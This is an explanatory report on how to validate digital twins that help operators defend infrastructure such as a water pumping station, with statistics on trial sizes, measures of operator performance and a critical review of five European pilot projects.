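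Comparing each prediction with what happens is a good way to find worn equipment and missing physics, because both cause recurring errors. But if staff retrain the twin whenever it disagrees with the plant, they may train it on falsified readings and remove the disagreement that would have warned them of an attack. *BALLAST* treats a gap between twin and sensors that opens over weeks as a maintenance problem, so an attacker who falsifies readings gradually could go unnoticed. Before retraining the twin, staff should measure the equipment by hand to check whether the equipment has really worn.

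Showing uncertainty helps with ordinary errors, but the usual range doesn't account for deception. The screen in the example might show 3.03 metres, plus or minus 0.05, when the real level is above 4 metres. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), a simulation study, estimates how likely it is that wear, weather or an attack caused an unusual reading. This gives the operator more information than a range does. However, the method still depends on the reading looking unusual, and according to the study, false data can escape detection if they fit the model of how the sensors should behave.

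### Running the plant without the twin

Any defence can fail, so the utility needs a way to operate without the twin. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026), a study of earlier reviews, reports that many twins lack backup systems that take over after a failure.

The utility should decide in advance when to stop using the twin, for example when two level sensors differ by more than 0.3 metres or no data have arrived for fifteen minutes. At that point the software should withdraw its proposals, because a busy operator may keep approving them if it only adds a warning.

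Some protection should work without the twin or the network. Spirito and colleagues strongly recommend passive safety features such as analogue interlocks, which don't depend on active systems or outside power. In the tank example, a float that rises with the water could cut off the pump at 4.8 metres. This would have prevented the overflow, and an attacker couldn't trigger it by falsifying the level reading.

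For everything else, staff need gauges they can read at the station, a local panel that controls the pump, and a printed list of safe pump settings for different times of day. They also need to test the plan at a realistic scale. If a twin serves 30 stations and the utility has five technicians who need 40 minutes for each one, the last stations wait four hours for a visit, which is as long as the tank in the original example takes to overflow. A successful drill at one station therefore wouldn't prove that the plan works for all 30.

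Returning the twin to normal use can take longer than switching it off. Staff can restore a saved copy, but if someone has been falsifying readings for months, recent copies may contain the same errors. Staff then have to find out when the falsification began, restore a copy made before then, and update it with readings they have checked by hand. Until they finish, the twin should run in shadow operation.

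## How should such a system be validated?

Before a utility relies on a twin to help protect its pumping station, it needs evidence for four claims:

- The twin predicts the plant's behaviour well enough for the decisions it supports.
- The software blocks every action that nobody has approved.
- Operators make better decisions with the system than without it.
- The whole arrangement works within the organisation's procedures, on a night shift as well as in a demonstration.

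A system can pass three of these and fail the fourth. For example, the Greek grid assistant has a well-tested approval gate, but there is little evidence that its line flows match those of the real grid. Even an accurate twin with a perfect gate is little help if the only person with the authority to approve is unavailable.

Engineers can test the first claim by comparing forecasts with readings, and the second by trying to get commands past the gate. Testing the third requires operators and a baseline to compare them with. Testing the fourth requires the utility's real rosters, phone numbers and contractors.

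### How accurate the twin has to be

The required accuracy depends on the decision. In the original tank example, typical errors of 5% in the two flow meters could move the forecast overflow from 1:00 a.m. to anywhere between 12:23 and 1:53 a.m. The deadline for deciding could then be 11:43 p.m. instead of 12:20 a.m.

The operator needs to know how many minutes the overflow forecast may be wrong by, and how large that error gets on the worst evenings. A supplier might report that the twin's tank levels are usually accurate to within a few centimetres, which is useful but not enough.

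### From old records to the live plant

The safest and cheapest test is a replay. Engineers feed the twin the readings and logs from a past incident in their original order, at each step holding back everything that arrived later. They then check how accurate its forecasts were and when it would have raised an alarm. They should also replay ordinary weeks to count false alarms. Tuning the twin on the same incident inflates the result, so developers need to set some records aside before tuning.

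Replay can't show what would have happened if staff had responded differently, because the records contain only the response they chose. To test the twin's forecast for a different response, staff could slow the real pump for half an hour on a quiet afternoon and compare the tank level with the prediction.

Laboratory simulation lets engineers stage attacks that the station has never experienced and repeat them many times. They can also attack the approval gate by sending an expired approval, using one twice or cutting the network halfway through a command. Engineers should also check that the test can detect a failure. Mylonas and colleagues installed a harmless tool that wasn't on their list of permitted tools. The software blocked it in normal use and ran it when they switched the list off, so they knew that the test reached that check.

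The simulated plant should use a different model from the twin. Otherwise the two will share the same mistakes, and the twin's forecasts will look more accurate than they are. Even a good laboratory can test only the attacks that somebody thought of.

Realistic exercises put working operators in a simulated control room, with phones ringing and other work to do. This is the first stage that can test whether operators catch a bad recommendation. *A human factor–centric validation of a security management system* (Piekert, Stelkens-Kobsch et al., 2025) recommends such simulations for later stages of the PRAETORIAN system because they are more realistic and give operators more opportunity to use it. The utility can test its procedures at the same time, for example by calling the on-call manager at three in the morning and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can approve an action. However,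 operators know they are in an exercise and are probably more alert than on an ordinary night.

Shadow operation tests the system on real data, including the gaps, maintenance work and odd readings that a laboratory leaves out. The utility can measure the real false-alarm rate and compare the software's proposals with what staff did. When the two differ, though, it may never find out which was right. If operators can't see the proposals, the utility won't learn how they would review them. But showing the proposals may influence operators' decisions, so that the comparison is no longer between two independent judgements.

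In limited live use, approved commands reach the plant. The utility might start with one easily reversed action on one pump, only during hours when extra staff are present, and with a written rule for stopping the trial. This stage shows whether approvals arrive in time and whether staff keep checking commands once they are used to the system. It probably won't show how they would handle an attack. Most stations go a year without an attack anyway, so a year without one is weak evidence that the system works.

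*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for an assistant in a control room at the particle physics laboratory CERN, also proposes laboratory tests followed by a pilot in routine operation. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These marks are easy to collect, but an operator misled by a wrong suggestion will mark it as correct, so someone has to check the marks later, when the real cause is known.

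### The European methodology

Air traffic researchers have a formal version of this staged approach, the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). According to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series* (2022), it was first produced in 2005 to help more research ideas reach operational use. Piekert and colleagues applied it to infrastructure security in PRAETORIAN.

A draft guide by CAATS II (2009), an air traffic research project funded by the European Commission, describes the methodology's three parts. A lifecycle model divides development into phases, and a planning framework organises the tests. A "case-based approach" combines the results of many tests into a case on each question that matters to the people involved, such as whether the concept is safe.

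Research projects usually work in the first three phases:

- In V1 (scope), researchers describe the idea in enough detail to identify its possible benefits. For the pumping station, they might establish that operators need help to tell a leak from a false reading.
- In V2 (feasibility), they build prototypes and find out whether the idea is technically possible and whether people can work with it. A few operators might try an early twin on replayed incidents.
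- In V3 (integration), they combine the parts into a prototype close to the final product and test it in scenarios that represent real conditions. The twin, the SCADA screen and the security centre would now have to work together.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking (2015), which managed a large European air traffic research programme, used V3 to judge whether a solution was ready for industrial development.

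CAATS II explains that early safety tests should mainly improve the design while it is still easy to change, and later ones should gather evidence that the finished concept is acceptably safe. If a utility involves its operators only after buying a system, it will still find the faults, but they will cost more to fix.

The guide also shows how a test can hide a hazard. Two projects studied a procedure in which one aircraft keeps its distance from another. The first project found a serious risk that a crew would follow the wrong aircraft. Crews were supposed to read back the other aircraft's position, but they sometimes left this out and the controller didn't notice. The risk disappeared in the second project's simulation because the equipment sent the other aircraft's identity automatically, but nobody had made that equipment a safety requirement. The team recognised the equipment's importance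 only because some members had worked on the first project.

The same thing could happen if a utility tested its operators in a laboratory with two level sensors and then installed the twin at a station with one. Each test report should therefore list what the test assumed about equipment, staffing and data.

The methodology needs additions for a twin. V1 to V3 end before shadow operation and live use, and CAATS II notes that projects rarely carry out the later safety monitoring. ATC Network adds that the methodology has mostly been used for new procedures and computer aids for people in existing roles, and that AI's benefits will vary after deployment with the quality of its data. A utility would have to repeat some tests for as long as it uses the system. It can automate the replays and the attacks on the gate and run them after every software update. It should retest operators when the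 screen changes or the twin starts making different kinds of mistakes.

### What to measure

Lam and colleagues list misread outputs, slow responses and wrong actions among the risks of putting a person in the loop. No single measure covers all of these, and most of the useful ones can mislead when used alone.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Compare forecasts with later readings, in units that matter to the decision | A good average hides a few very bad evenings |
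| False alarms | Count alarms during normal operation | A quiet test period makes the rate look low |
| Missed alarms | Stage attacks and count those that raise no alarm | Staged attacks may be easier to detect than real ones |
| Detection of wrong recommendations | Plant errors and count how many the operators reject | An operator who rejects everything gets a perfect score |
| Time to decision | Measure from the first abnormal reading to the decision, including simulation time | The fastest approvals may be the ones nobody read |
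| Workload | Ask operators to rate their effort, or count the routine calls they miss | Effort also falls when people stop checking |
| Situation awareness | Pause the exercise, blank the screens and ask where the tank level is heading | The questions teach operators what to watch |
| Harm avoided | Simulate the results of decisions made with and without the twin | The answer is only as good as the simulator |

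Harm avoided is the measure closest to what a utility wants to know, but it has to include any harm the twin causes when there is no attack. Suppose the twin would prevent 6,000 household-hours without water in an attack that happens once in ten years. If it also causes ten needless interruptions a year, each leaving households without water for a total of 100 household-hours, it adds 10,000 household-hours over the same ten years. The town would be better off without the twin, even though it would look like a clear success in an exercise that simulated only the attack.

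### What a usability score measures

Projects often use the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire with ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half the statements are favourable, such as that the system is easy to use, and half are unfavourable. The score for a favourable statement is its rating minus 1, and the score for an unfavourable one is 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives an overall score from 0 to 100.

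A user who answers 3 to every question scores 50, so the usability score isn't the percentage of tasks that went well. PRAETORIAN averaged 53, which Piekert and colleagues interpret as low but not yet unacceptable.

The questionnaire is quick and helps designers see whether people struggle with a system. It reveals little about safety because none of its statements covers whether the user's decisions were right. One covers whether the user felt confident, and an operator with strong automation bias would readily agree with it. If a designer removed the competing forecasts and left one large "approve" button, the score might rise while operators caught fewer errors. A low score deserves more attention than a high one, since an operator who can't find the "reject" button in an emergency is a safety problem.

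### How many trials are enough?

The upper limit on *BALLAST*'s violation rate after 50 clean runs came from a formula that works for any test without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

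For the 1,416 clean runs of the Greek assistant, the bound is about 0.2%. However, only 180 of those runs tested approval, which raises the bound for the approval gate to about 1.7%. Those 180 runs repeated the same 15 tasks. If the repeats added no information, there would be only 15 trials and the bound would be 18%. The repeats probably added something, so a fair bound lies between 1.7% and 18%. Mylonas and colleagues caution that their bounds apply to this fixed set of tasks and not to live operation.

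Repeating the same test is a particularly poor way to test a gate, because the same code usually does the same thing with the same input. If a programmer forgot to put a check on one route to the pump, a thousand attempts by another route won't reveal the missing check. Testers learn more by trying every route they can find.

The formula also shows how long shadow operation has to last. *BALLAST* proposes 14 days. A detector that makes one assessment an hour would make 336 in that time, and even if it raised no false alarms, its true rate could still be one every five days or so. At a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 normal intervals, about half of all alarms would be genuine. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years. Replaying old records can supply most of those hours if the plant hasn't changed much.

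Tests of operators are usually much smaller. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5% of wrong recommendations, a utility needs 59 independent trials without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To allow one miss, it has to plan for 93 trials from the start, or 124 to allow two. The larger tests may be worth the trouble, because a good team that misses only 2% of wrong recommendations would fail the 59-trial test about 70% of the time.

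All these numbers assume that each trial is independent, but trials by the same person aren't. Suppose one in five operators never thinks to question the level sensor and the others always do, so the true miss rate is 20%. If the utility picks one operator and runs 59 trials, it has an 80% chance of picking a careful one and seeing a perfect record. With 59 different operators, the chance of a perfect record is about two in a million.

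Real operators are less extreme. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent trials is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per operator and r measures how similar one operator's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.2, 60 trials from six operators doing ten each are equivalent to about 21 independent trials, and a record with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 13%.

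Scenarios from one template have the same weakness. If all 59 planted errors involve a stuck sensor and a needless pump stop, the test measures only how well operators handle stuck sensors. Operators might still overlook a leak that the twin has missed.

### Comparing operators with and without the twin

A fair comparison would have each operator work through some scenarios with the twin and others with their current tools. Half the operators would have the twin for any given scenario, so that neither scenario difficulty nor operator skill would bias the comparison. An operator might have the twin for four of eight scenarios. In two of these it would give good advice, in one it would wrongly recommend stopping the pump, and in one it would report normal operation during an attack. Uneventful sessions in between would make the errors less predictable.

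The utility should write down beforehand what counts as a good decision in each scenario and how much improvement it wants to see. Reviewers can then score the decisions without knowing who had the twin. Similarly, when their software couldn't score an answer, Mylonas and colleagues had two of their own team judge it separately, without knowing which version of the system had produced it. They also excluded any run in which a planted fault failed to appear, and the same rule would also be sensible for planted recommendations.

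It would help to include a third group with a cheaper aid, such as a display that calculates the tank level from the flow meters. If those operators do as well as the ones with the twin, the utility could save a lot of money and maintenance.

The number of operators needed depends on the size of the effect to be detected. If each operator faced one false all-clear, about 40 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Bono's trial (46% of analysts missed the threat, against 17% without AI). Detecting a rise from 17% to 27% would take about 270 in each group. Few utilities have that many operators, so several would have to run the same scenarios and pool their results. They should analyse each operator's decisions together as a unit, for the reasons above.

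Results should also be reported separately for scenarios where the twin's advice is right and those where it is wrong. Suppose that operators with their present tools decide badly in 20% of scenarios. With the twin, they decide badly in 8% of scenarios when its advice is right and 46% when it is wrong. On average, the twin then helps as long as its advice is wrong less than about 32% of the time. But an attacker who can falsify the level sensor can make the advice wrong during the attack, when operators would be expected to decide badly 46% of the time. The utility should therefore set a separate limit on how often operators decide badly when the advice is wrong, and good results in the other scenarios should not make up for exceeding it.

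## What have pilot deployments shown?

Five European research projects have built digital twins to help protect infrastructure, and most have shown them to staff at sites such as ports, airports and hospitals. The results published so far mainly record what those staff thought of the tools. None compares operators' decisions with and without a twin or describes a site that now relies on one.

### Four days with PRAETORIAN

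PRAETORIAN has published the most detailed results. Its toolset detects physical intruders with cameras, drone detectors and other sensors, and monitors computer networks for attacks. Digital twins of the sites help combine the two kinds of alert. The system then forecasts how the damage could spread to other infrastructure, recommends a response, and can send warnings to emergency services and the public.

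Piekert and colleagues evaluated the toolset in four exercises, each with its own group of participants and its own attack:

- At a hydropower plant, attackers take over the cameras and entrance controls, drive a van onto the site, and run the turbines at full capacity. Flooding and a power cut threaten a hospital downstream.
- Drones carrying explosives attack a power plant and a port. Security staff stop the ones in the air, but some underwater drones reach the port and blow up an oil tank.
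- At another port, attackers explode a van beside the fuel tanks, close to a cruise ship with more than 5,000 passengers. A nearby airport locks down, and the city's main hospital receives more victims than it can treat.
- A thief steals a sample from a high-security biological laboratory, and attackers take it across a border to release it at an airport.

The 24 participants came from three emergency services, a laboratory, two hospitals, two ports, two airports, a power plant and a hydropower plant. None of them knew the scenarios in advance. Each exercise lasted one working day and took place by video conference. The organisers introduced the project and its tools in the morning and went through the attack step by step in the afternoon. For most steps, they described what had happened, asked which systems and procedures the participants would currently use, demonstrated the PRAETORIAN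 tools and collected comments.

The participants had their own logins and could click along. A few shared their screens and followed instructions, but mostly the developers operated the tools while everyone else watched. The organisers simulated the alerts. Only the second exercise, with the drones, ran some of its steps live on a digital twin. A strike kept some of its eight participants away. They watched a recording and sent written feedback the next day, so they rated the exercise without a chance to try the twin or ask questions.

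The participants also had little to decide. In the hydropower scenario, the system recommends warning other infrastructures so that they can switch to backup power, and the plant's security staff warn them, but this decision was scripted. Piekert and colleagues do not report any participant approving or rejecting a proposal, or any control of live equipment.

### What the participants thought

After each exercise, the participants rated 31 statements about the whole system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

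| Statement about PRAETORIAN | Average out of 5 | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| It will improve my situation awareness | 4.13 | Yes |
| It gives helpful decision support | 4.04 | Yes |
| I would trust its information | 3.96 | Yes |
| I would like to use it in real operations | 3.88 | Yes |
| It is compatible with current procedures and systems | 3.04 | Yes |
| It is user-friendly | 3.00 | Yes |
| It displays too much information | 3.13 | No (lower is better) |
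| It needs improvement | 4.13 | No (lower is better) |
| It is intuitive to use | 2.83 | No |
| It would fit easily into my current workflow | 2.71 | No |

To pass, PRAETORIAN needed an average score of at least 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") on each favourable statement and below 3 on each unfavourable one. A system would therefore pass on every favourable statement even if everybody were indifferent to it. PRAETORIAN passed on 26 of the 31 statements, but only just reached the pass mark on user-friendliness.

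Two of the passes reflect which features operators want, rather than what they thought of the system itself. The highest average in the questionnaire, 4.46, was for a statement that PRAETORIAN *should* warn users when sensors or important processes are unavailable. The other statement, that it should let users look up past data, averaged 4.13.

The low scores are also uncertain. The average for "intuitive to use" has a margin of error of more than 0.4 either way, because there were only 24 answers and they varied widely. The true average for similar users could be slightly above 3 or well below it. The score for situation awareness is much more precise, with a margin of about 0.2, because the participants largely agreed. Both margins are probably too narrow, since people in the same exercise saw the same demonstration and heard each other's comments.

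The larger problem with the favourable scores is that there was no control group. Participants rated the statement about situation awareness by comparing PRAETORIAN with their current situation, but nobody worked through the same attack with just their usual tools. Their score of 4.13 therefore shows only that they expected to understand an attack better with PRAETORIAN.

The trust score is even harder to interpret. The published outlines of the four scenarios contain no wrong recommendations, so the participants had no chance to catch one. Given automation bias, high trust after a demonstration in which the software is always right is not reassuring.

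### A usability score of 53

The mean usability score was 53.22 out of 100, and it varied widely between the exercises:

| Exercise | Participants | Mean usability score |
|---|---|---|
| Hydropower plant | 5 | 58.00 |
| Power plant and port | 8 | 47.81 |
| Port, hospital and airport | 6 | 64.58 |
| Laboratory and airport | 5 | 42.50 |

The overall figure is the average of the four exercise scores. Averaged over the 24 people, it would be about 53.0. The last exercise has the lowest score, even though the project used what it learned in each exercise to improve the next, sometimes including the tools. This doesn't mean the system got worse, because the groups were small, had different jobs and saw different attacks.

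Lack of training may explain some of the poor scores, since the participants had first seen the tools that morning. Piekert and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity could be why people found too much information on the screen, so they count their "no operator overload" criterion as partly met although the rating failed. This is generous because, while training might well have helped, nobody tested it, and participants suggested adding filters instead.

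Some participants were also poorly qualified to evaluate PRAETORIAN's tools. One lacked the computing knowledge to judge the cyberattack detection tool. Others had no authority to warn the public, so they couldn't easily compare the warning tools with current methods. Several filled in the questionnaire later, on their own, and may have forgotten details by then.

The discussions after the exercises may be more useful to a designer than the scores. Participants liked seeing physical and cyber attacks together and learning about incidents at other sites. They doubted that companies would share confidential data, and some worried that a system holding so much of it could become a single point of failure. Some also wanted messages to go through a central contact point instead of directly between infrastructures. Who receives a warning matters because even an accurate forecast that a hospital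 will flood is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to act on it.

Piekert and colleagues conclude that the concept is feasible in principle but needs better interfaces, better procedures and a clearer division of responsibilities. For later stages, they recommend realistic human-in-the-loop simulations, which would involve a larger, more varied group of users and record objective results, such as response times, that the four exercises did not record.

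### The public account

CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results, gives a more favourable account. *Resilient infrastructure in an age of terrorism and cyberattacks* reports that the project tested the system at the ports of Valencia and Bordeaux, Zagreb Airport, and the Peruća hydropower plant in Croatia. It describes first responders' feedback as very positive, and quotes the project's coordinator, Frédéric Guyomard of the French electricity company EDF, as saying that the system let them see and manage several incidents at once.

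This doesn't necessarily contradict the questionnaire. First responders came from only three of the organisations in the validation, and Piekert and colleagues don't report their scores separately, so the responders may have been more enthusiastic than the other participants. The project may also have collected comments at other demonstrations. Even the full group rated the idea well. But the public account doesn't mention that the average user found the system hard to fit into daily work, or that the people who rated it had joined by video.

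### PRECINCT's living labs

PRECINCT, which ran from 2021 to 2023, used "living labs", where organisations in a real city try out a new system together. According to imec's *PRECINCT*, a page by a Belgian research institute that helped to build the twins, 42 organisations from 12 countries took part. The four cities had different concerns:

| City | Threats | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Antwerp | Flooding | Water and transport |
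| Ljubljana | Bombs and cyberattacks | Energy, telecommunications and transport |
| Athens | Cyberattacks, terrorism and earthquakes | Transport |
| Bologna | Combined physical and cyberattacks, and false news | Transport and telecommunications |

Each lab combined digital twins with serious games, which are games designed for training or planning. In Antwerp, the twin linked the water system to roads, tunnels and underground tram lines. It used a flood model of the city, very short-term rain forecasts and data from the local water company. Its users, in the command post that coordinates the police and emergency services, could simulate a flood and see which routes it would block.

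The exercise simulated a catastrophic flood. Authorities had to redirect traffic, help stranded or injured people, and choose routes for emergency vehicles. The command post also used the games to specify threat scenarios, which could help it plan how infrastructure companies should exchange information. imec describes the purpose of the work but gives no figures for how accurate the flood forecasts were or how well the authorities responded, and it does not report any control of live equipment.

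Antwerp could be a good place to collect such figures, because heavy rain floods the city increasingly often. After each storm, engineers could compare the twin's forecast with the streets that flooded. They could rarely make that comparison for a twin that models attacks on an airport, because few attacks occur.

The members of the Athens lab were the city's international airport, its metro and the company that ran the motorway to the airport. In the lab's scenario, attackers get malware into the airport's door controls and information screens through an airport supplier. They leave bags containing explosives in the airport and the metro station, then use false announcements to steer passengers towards the bags.

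The twin looked for unusual network traffic, combined alerts from the different companies, and simulated how the attack would affect the transport network. It then gave operators a list of actions that could limit the damage. In the scenario, after the airport confirms the attack, the motorway company redirects drivers, the metro stops its trains at the nearest station, and airport police begin an evacuation. People make these decisions, but the published account doesn't describe a required approval step or any case where someone rejected an action on the list. It also doesn't report that the twin controlled any trains, doors or road signs.

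Here too, the main result comes from a questionnaire. The project reports that 14 respondents gave the twin an average of 4.40 out of 5 for being a significant improvement on their present methods, and 4.26 for identifying threats correctly. The second figure is the respondents' opinion rather than a measurement of accuracy. The project also states that incidents reached the operators with almost no delay, but does not give the delay in seconds.

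(The averages are also a little odd. Fourteen whole-number ratings can average 4.29 or 4.36, but not 4.30, a figure that appears several times. Most of the averages and their spreads fit ten answers exactly, so some respondents may have skipped these questions.)

In Athens, respondents gave the system as a whole its lowest rating, 3.40, for how easily it would connect to their existing systems. PRAETORIAN also scored lowest on fit with current work. The two scores aren't comparable because the questions and respondents differed, but they suggest the same difficulty. An operator can like a demonstration and still not see how to connect the new system to a twenty-year-old control system and its procedures.

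### ATLANTIS and its 40% goal

ATLANTIS followed, running from October 2022 to September 2025 at a cost of €12.7 million, according to *Project Atlantis*, a page by Petrol, a Slovenian energy company that took part. The project was slow to reach its users. Halfway through, in March 2024, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* still described the development of methods and tools.

The results appeared in *Cross-CI Assessment of Risks and Cascading Effects in ATLANTIS Project* (2025). The project ran three large pilots with 13 scenarios between them:

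- Seven scenarios covered ports, railways, motorways, oil supply and telecommunications in Slovenia, Croatia, Italy and France.
- Two covered health care, logistics and border control in Greece and Cyprus.
- Four covered finance in Germany and Spain.

The organisations first listed the threats they faced, the equipment each threat could affect, and what depended on that equipment. They recorded the type of each dependency and how long a failure would take to spread. The software drew these links as a map, which participants could explore together on a shared digital twin platform. At a port, for example, the map might show that the control centre depends on a telecommunications company that has never considered the port a special customer.

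The software then calculated a risk score from 0 to 100 for each way that a piece of equipment could fail:

risk score = P(type of failure) × P(cause, given that failure) × impact × 100

Both probabilities assume that something has already disrupted the equipment. The impact is a number between 0 and 1, based on ratings for categories such as safety, money and the environment. The categories the organisation cares about most get more weight. A score below 25 counts as low risk, and one above 75 as critical.

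Scores calculated this way depend partly on how staff group the causes of a disruption. Suppose that a disrupted pump always stops, that stopping it is as harmful as the scale allows, and that there are five equally likely causes. Each cause then scores 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 100 = 20, which is "low risk". If staff grouped the five causes into one, the same stopped pump would score 100 and count as critical. The formula also leaves out how often disruptions happen, so a pump that fails every week can have the same score as one that fails once a century. The scores can help staff decide which cause to look at first, but not estimate how likely an attack is.

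For security reasons, the pilots didn't use real operational data in the risk calculations. The organisations supplied information about their dependencies, and the project team made up representative figures for the rest. With these figures, the developers could check that the software produced the expected maps and scores, but not whether a forecast matched what would happen at a real port.

To measure the benefit, the project gave participants a questionnaire before and after the exercises. It had 20 questions on preparedness and 10 on awareness, with answers from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (very effective). The goal was a 40% improvement. The reported improvements ranged from about 5% to 55%, depending on the scenario and the group, so some groups fell far short. The paper's results section says only that the project reached the goal "in several cases", while its conclusion presents the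 results as meeting the goal and in some cases exceeding it.

If the percentages are relative changes in the average rating, they also depend heavily on the starting point. A group that moves from 2.0 to 2.8 has improved by 40%, but one that starts at 4.0 can improve by at most 25% because the scale ends at 5. The paper acknowledges that high initial scores limited some of the gains. Conversely, a group that rated itself poorly at first could reach the goal with a modest change of opinion.

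Forty people answered the final questionnaire in the first pilot, which had seven scenarios, so each scenario had about six respondents if each person answered for only one. In a group of six with a starting average of 3, one person raising a rating by two points improves the average by 11%. The pilot also had no comparison group, and people who spend a workshop discussing how to prepare for an attack may well feel better prepared whatever software the organisers show them.

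The more convincing, though more modest, finding reported in *Cross-CI Assessment of Risks and Cascading Effects in ATLANTIS Project* is that the maps helped people from different companies discuss how a failure at one would affect the others. Participants rated this kind of communication among the best aspects of the system. A map of dependencies can be useful without an accurate simulation because the people using it can correct it. A map drawn on paper might provide much of the same benefit, but nobody tested this.

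ATLANTIS's design includes decision support and automatic countermeasures. The paper doesn't describe any pilot in which operators approved or rejected a countermeasure, or in which the software controlled live equipment.

*Enhancing the Resilience of Critical Infrastructures in Europe*, from Vicomtech, a Spanish research centre in the ATLANTIS project, says that policy recommendations from ATLANTIS and a sister project, SUNRISE, are based on real-world testing. ATLANTIS involved real organisations and their staff, but much of the data was not real. Vicomtech also lists obstacles that no pilot removed, including outdated technology, limited data sharing and a lack of common standards.

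### DYNABIC's four use cases

DYNABIC's design comes closest to the full loop of threat assessment, proposal and review. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers December 2022 to May 2024, describes seven connected components. The twin stores information about an infrastructure as a network of linked facts, so software can trace its dependencies. A simulator produces data on incidents and attacks, and other components look for the cause of an incident and estimate the risk to the business.

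Another component then chooses a response using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A language model explains the choice, and a chatbot with an animated face helps the staff of the security centre. *DYNABIC*, a page by the University of Duisburg-Essen, one of the partners, says that the software suggests changes to the protected systems and that the explanations should help operators, as the humans in the loop, decide on them.

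The project planned to test its framework in health care, a power grid, 5G mobile networks and traffic control. By May 2024 it had built first versions of the components and defined scenarios for the four use cases, but had no pilot results to report. CORDIS's *Dynamic business continuity of critical infrastructures on top of adaptive multi-level cybersecurity* lists a later document describing the final version of the framework. That confirms the developers delivered their software, but does not show how it performed with operators.

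The explanations would be the most interesting part to test with planted errors, because a fluent explanation could make a bad response more convincing. This may have happened in Bono's trial.

### eFORT and the power grid

eFORT, which ran from September 2022 to August 2026, is the only one of the five projects to concentrate on electricity. Enlit World's *eFORT*, an article by a communication specialist at a Norwegian innovation company, describes four demonstration sites. The Dutch one has the most to do with digital twins. TenneT, which runs the national high-voltage grid, and Delft University of Technology led it.

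The Dutch twin is meant for dealing with cascading failures and restoring power after a blackout. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn. After a large blackout, staff have to reconnect power stations and customers in an order that doesn't cause another collapse. Matija Naglic of TenneT stresses in Enlit World's *eFORT project developing a digital twin to tackle grid security* that the project's main aim is the applications that use the twin, more than the twin itself.

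The other three sites tested different technology:

- In Spain, the project worked on the SecureBox, a device that encrypts the data exchanged between systems, as part of a system for detecting and preventing intrusions.
- In a remote, mountainous part of northern Italy, it worked on islanding, which means disconnecting part of a grid and running it alone so that local customers keep their power.
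- In Ukraine, it worked on protecting a digital substation at Iltsi, according to a flyer from eFORT.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* contains the most recent official results, up to the end of August 2025. By then the project had built twins of transmission and distribution grids and combined them with reinforcement learning to plan how to restore power. It had also built a chatbot that answers operators' questions about alerts.

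The islanding software was tested in the conditions closest to a live plant. CORDIS reports successful tests "in laboratory and real network conditions", but doesn't say how many tests were run, how much of the network they involved, or whether the software switched any equipment. Because the tests were of the islanding software, they don't show that a digital twin improved a decision.

The published descriptions don't make clear whether the operator is in the loop or only on the loop during islanding. CORDIS concludes from the tests that software can keep a grid stable autonomously, and adds that a graphical interface was ready for operators to try at one of the sites. Security Talent's *eFORT Demo Workshop*, an announcement of a Dutch event in June 2026, calls the Italian demonstration a decision support system for restoring the grid, which suggests that a person makes the decisions.

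The project rates its tools at technology readiness level 5 to 6, on a European scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). Technology at these levels works in a realistic environment, but reaching level 7 requires a prototype that works in an operational one. Enlit World describes the demonstrations as tests in real-world environments, which could lead readers to think the tools were more mature than the project's rating indicates.

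The reported benefits have a similar gap. CORDIS mentions "measurable gains" in containing cascading failures and protecting substations but lists calculating them as the next step, so the gains remain the project's claim. One useful figure would be the share of simulated cascades that operators stop with the twin's advice, compared with the share they stop using their present tools.

### The five projects compared

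In this table, "user opinion" means participants' ratings or comments, and "measured performance" means results such as detection rates, forecast errors or response times. "Not reported" means the accounts described above contain no information, though the project may still have done the work.

| Project | Demonstration | What operators could approve or reject | User opinion | Measured performance | Live control or operational use |
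|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAETORIAN | Four one-day remote exercises, with some steps of one run live on a twin | The system gave recommendations, but no approvals or rejections reported | 24 people: situation awareness 4.13, fit with workflow 2.71, usability 53.22 out of 100 | None in the published validation | Not reported |
| PRECINCT | Living labs in four cities, including a simulated flood in Antwerp and an attack scenario in Athens | Athens operators received a list of possible actions, but no approvals or rejections reported | 14 respondents in Athens: improvement on present methods 4.40, ease of integration 3.40 | No figures reported | Not reported |
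| ATLANTIS | Three pilots with 13 scenarios and synthetic risk data | Not reported | Self-rated preparedness and awareness up by about 5% to 55%, with 40 respondents in the first pilot | Software checks on synthetic data, with no forecast errors or response times reported | Not reported |
| DYNABIC | Four use cases planned, results not reported | Changes suggested by the software, according to the design | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
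| eFORT | Grid twins built, with demonstrations under way at four sites in August 2025 | Unclear for islanding, not reported for the Dutch twin | Not reported | Islanding tests described as successful, with no figures reported | Islanding tests in "real network conditions", with routine use not reported |
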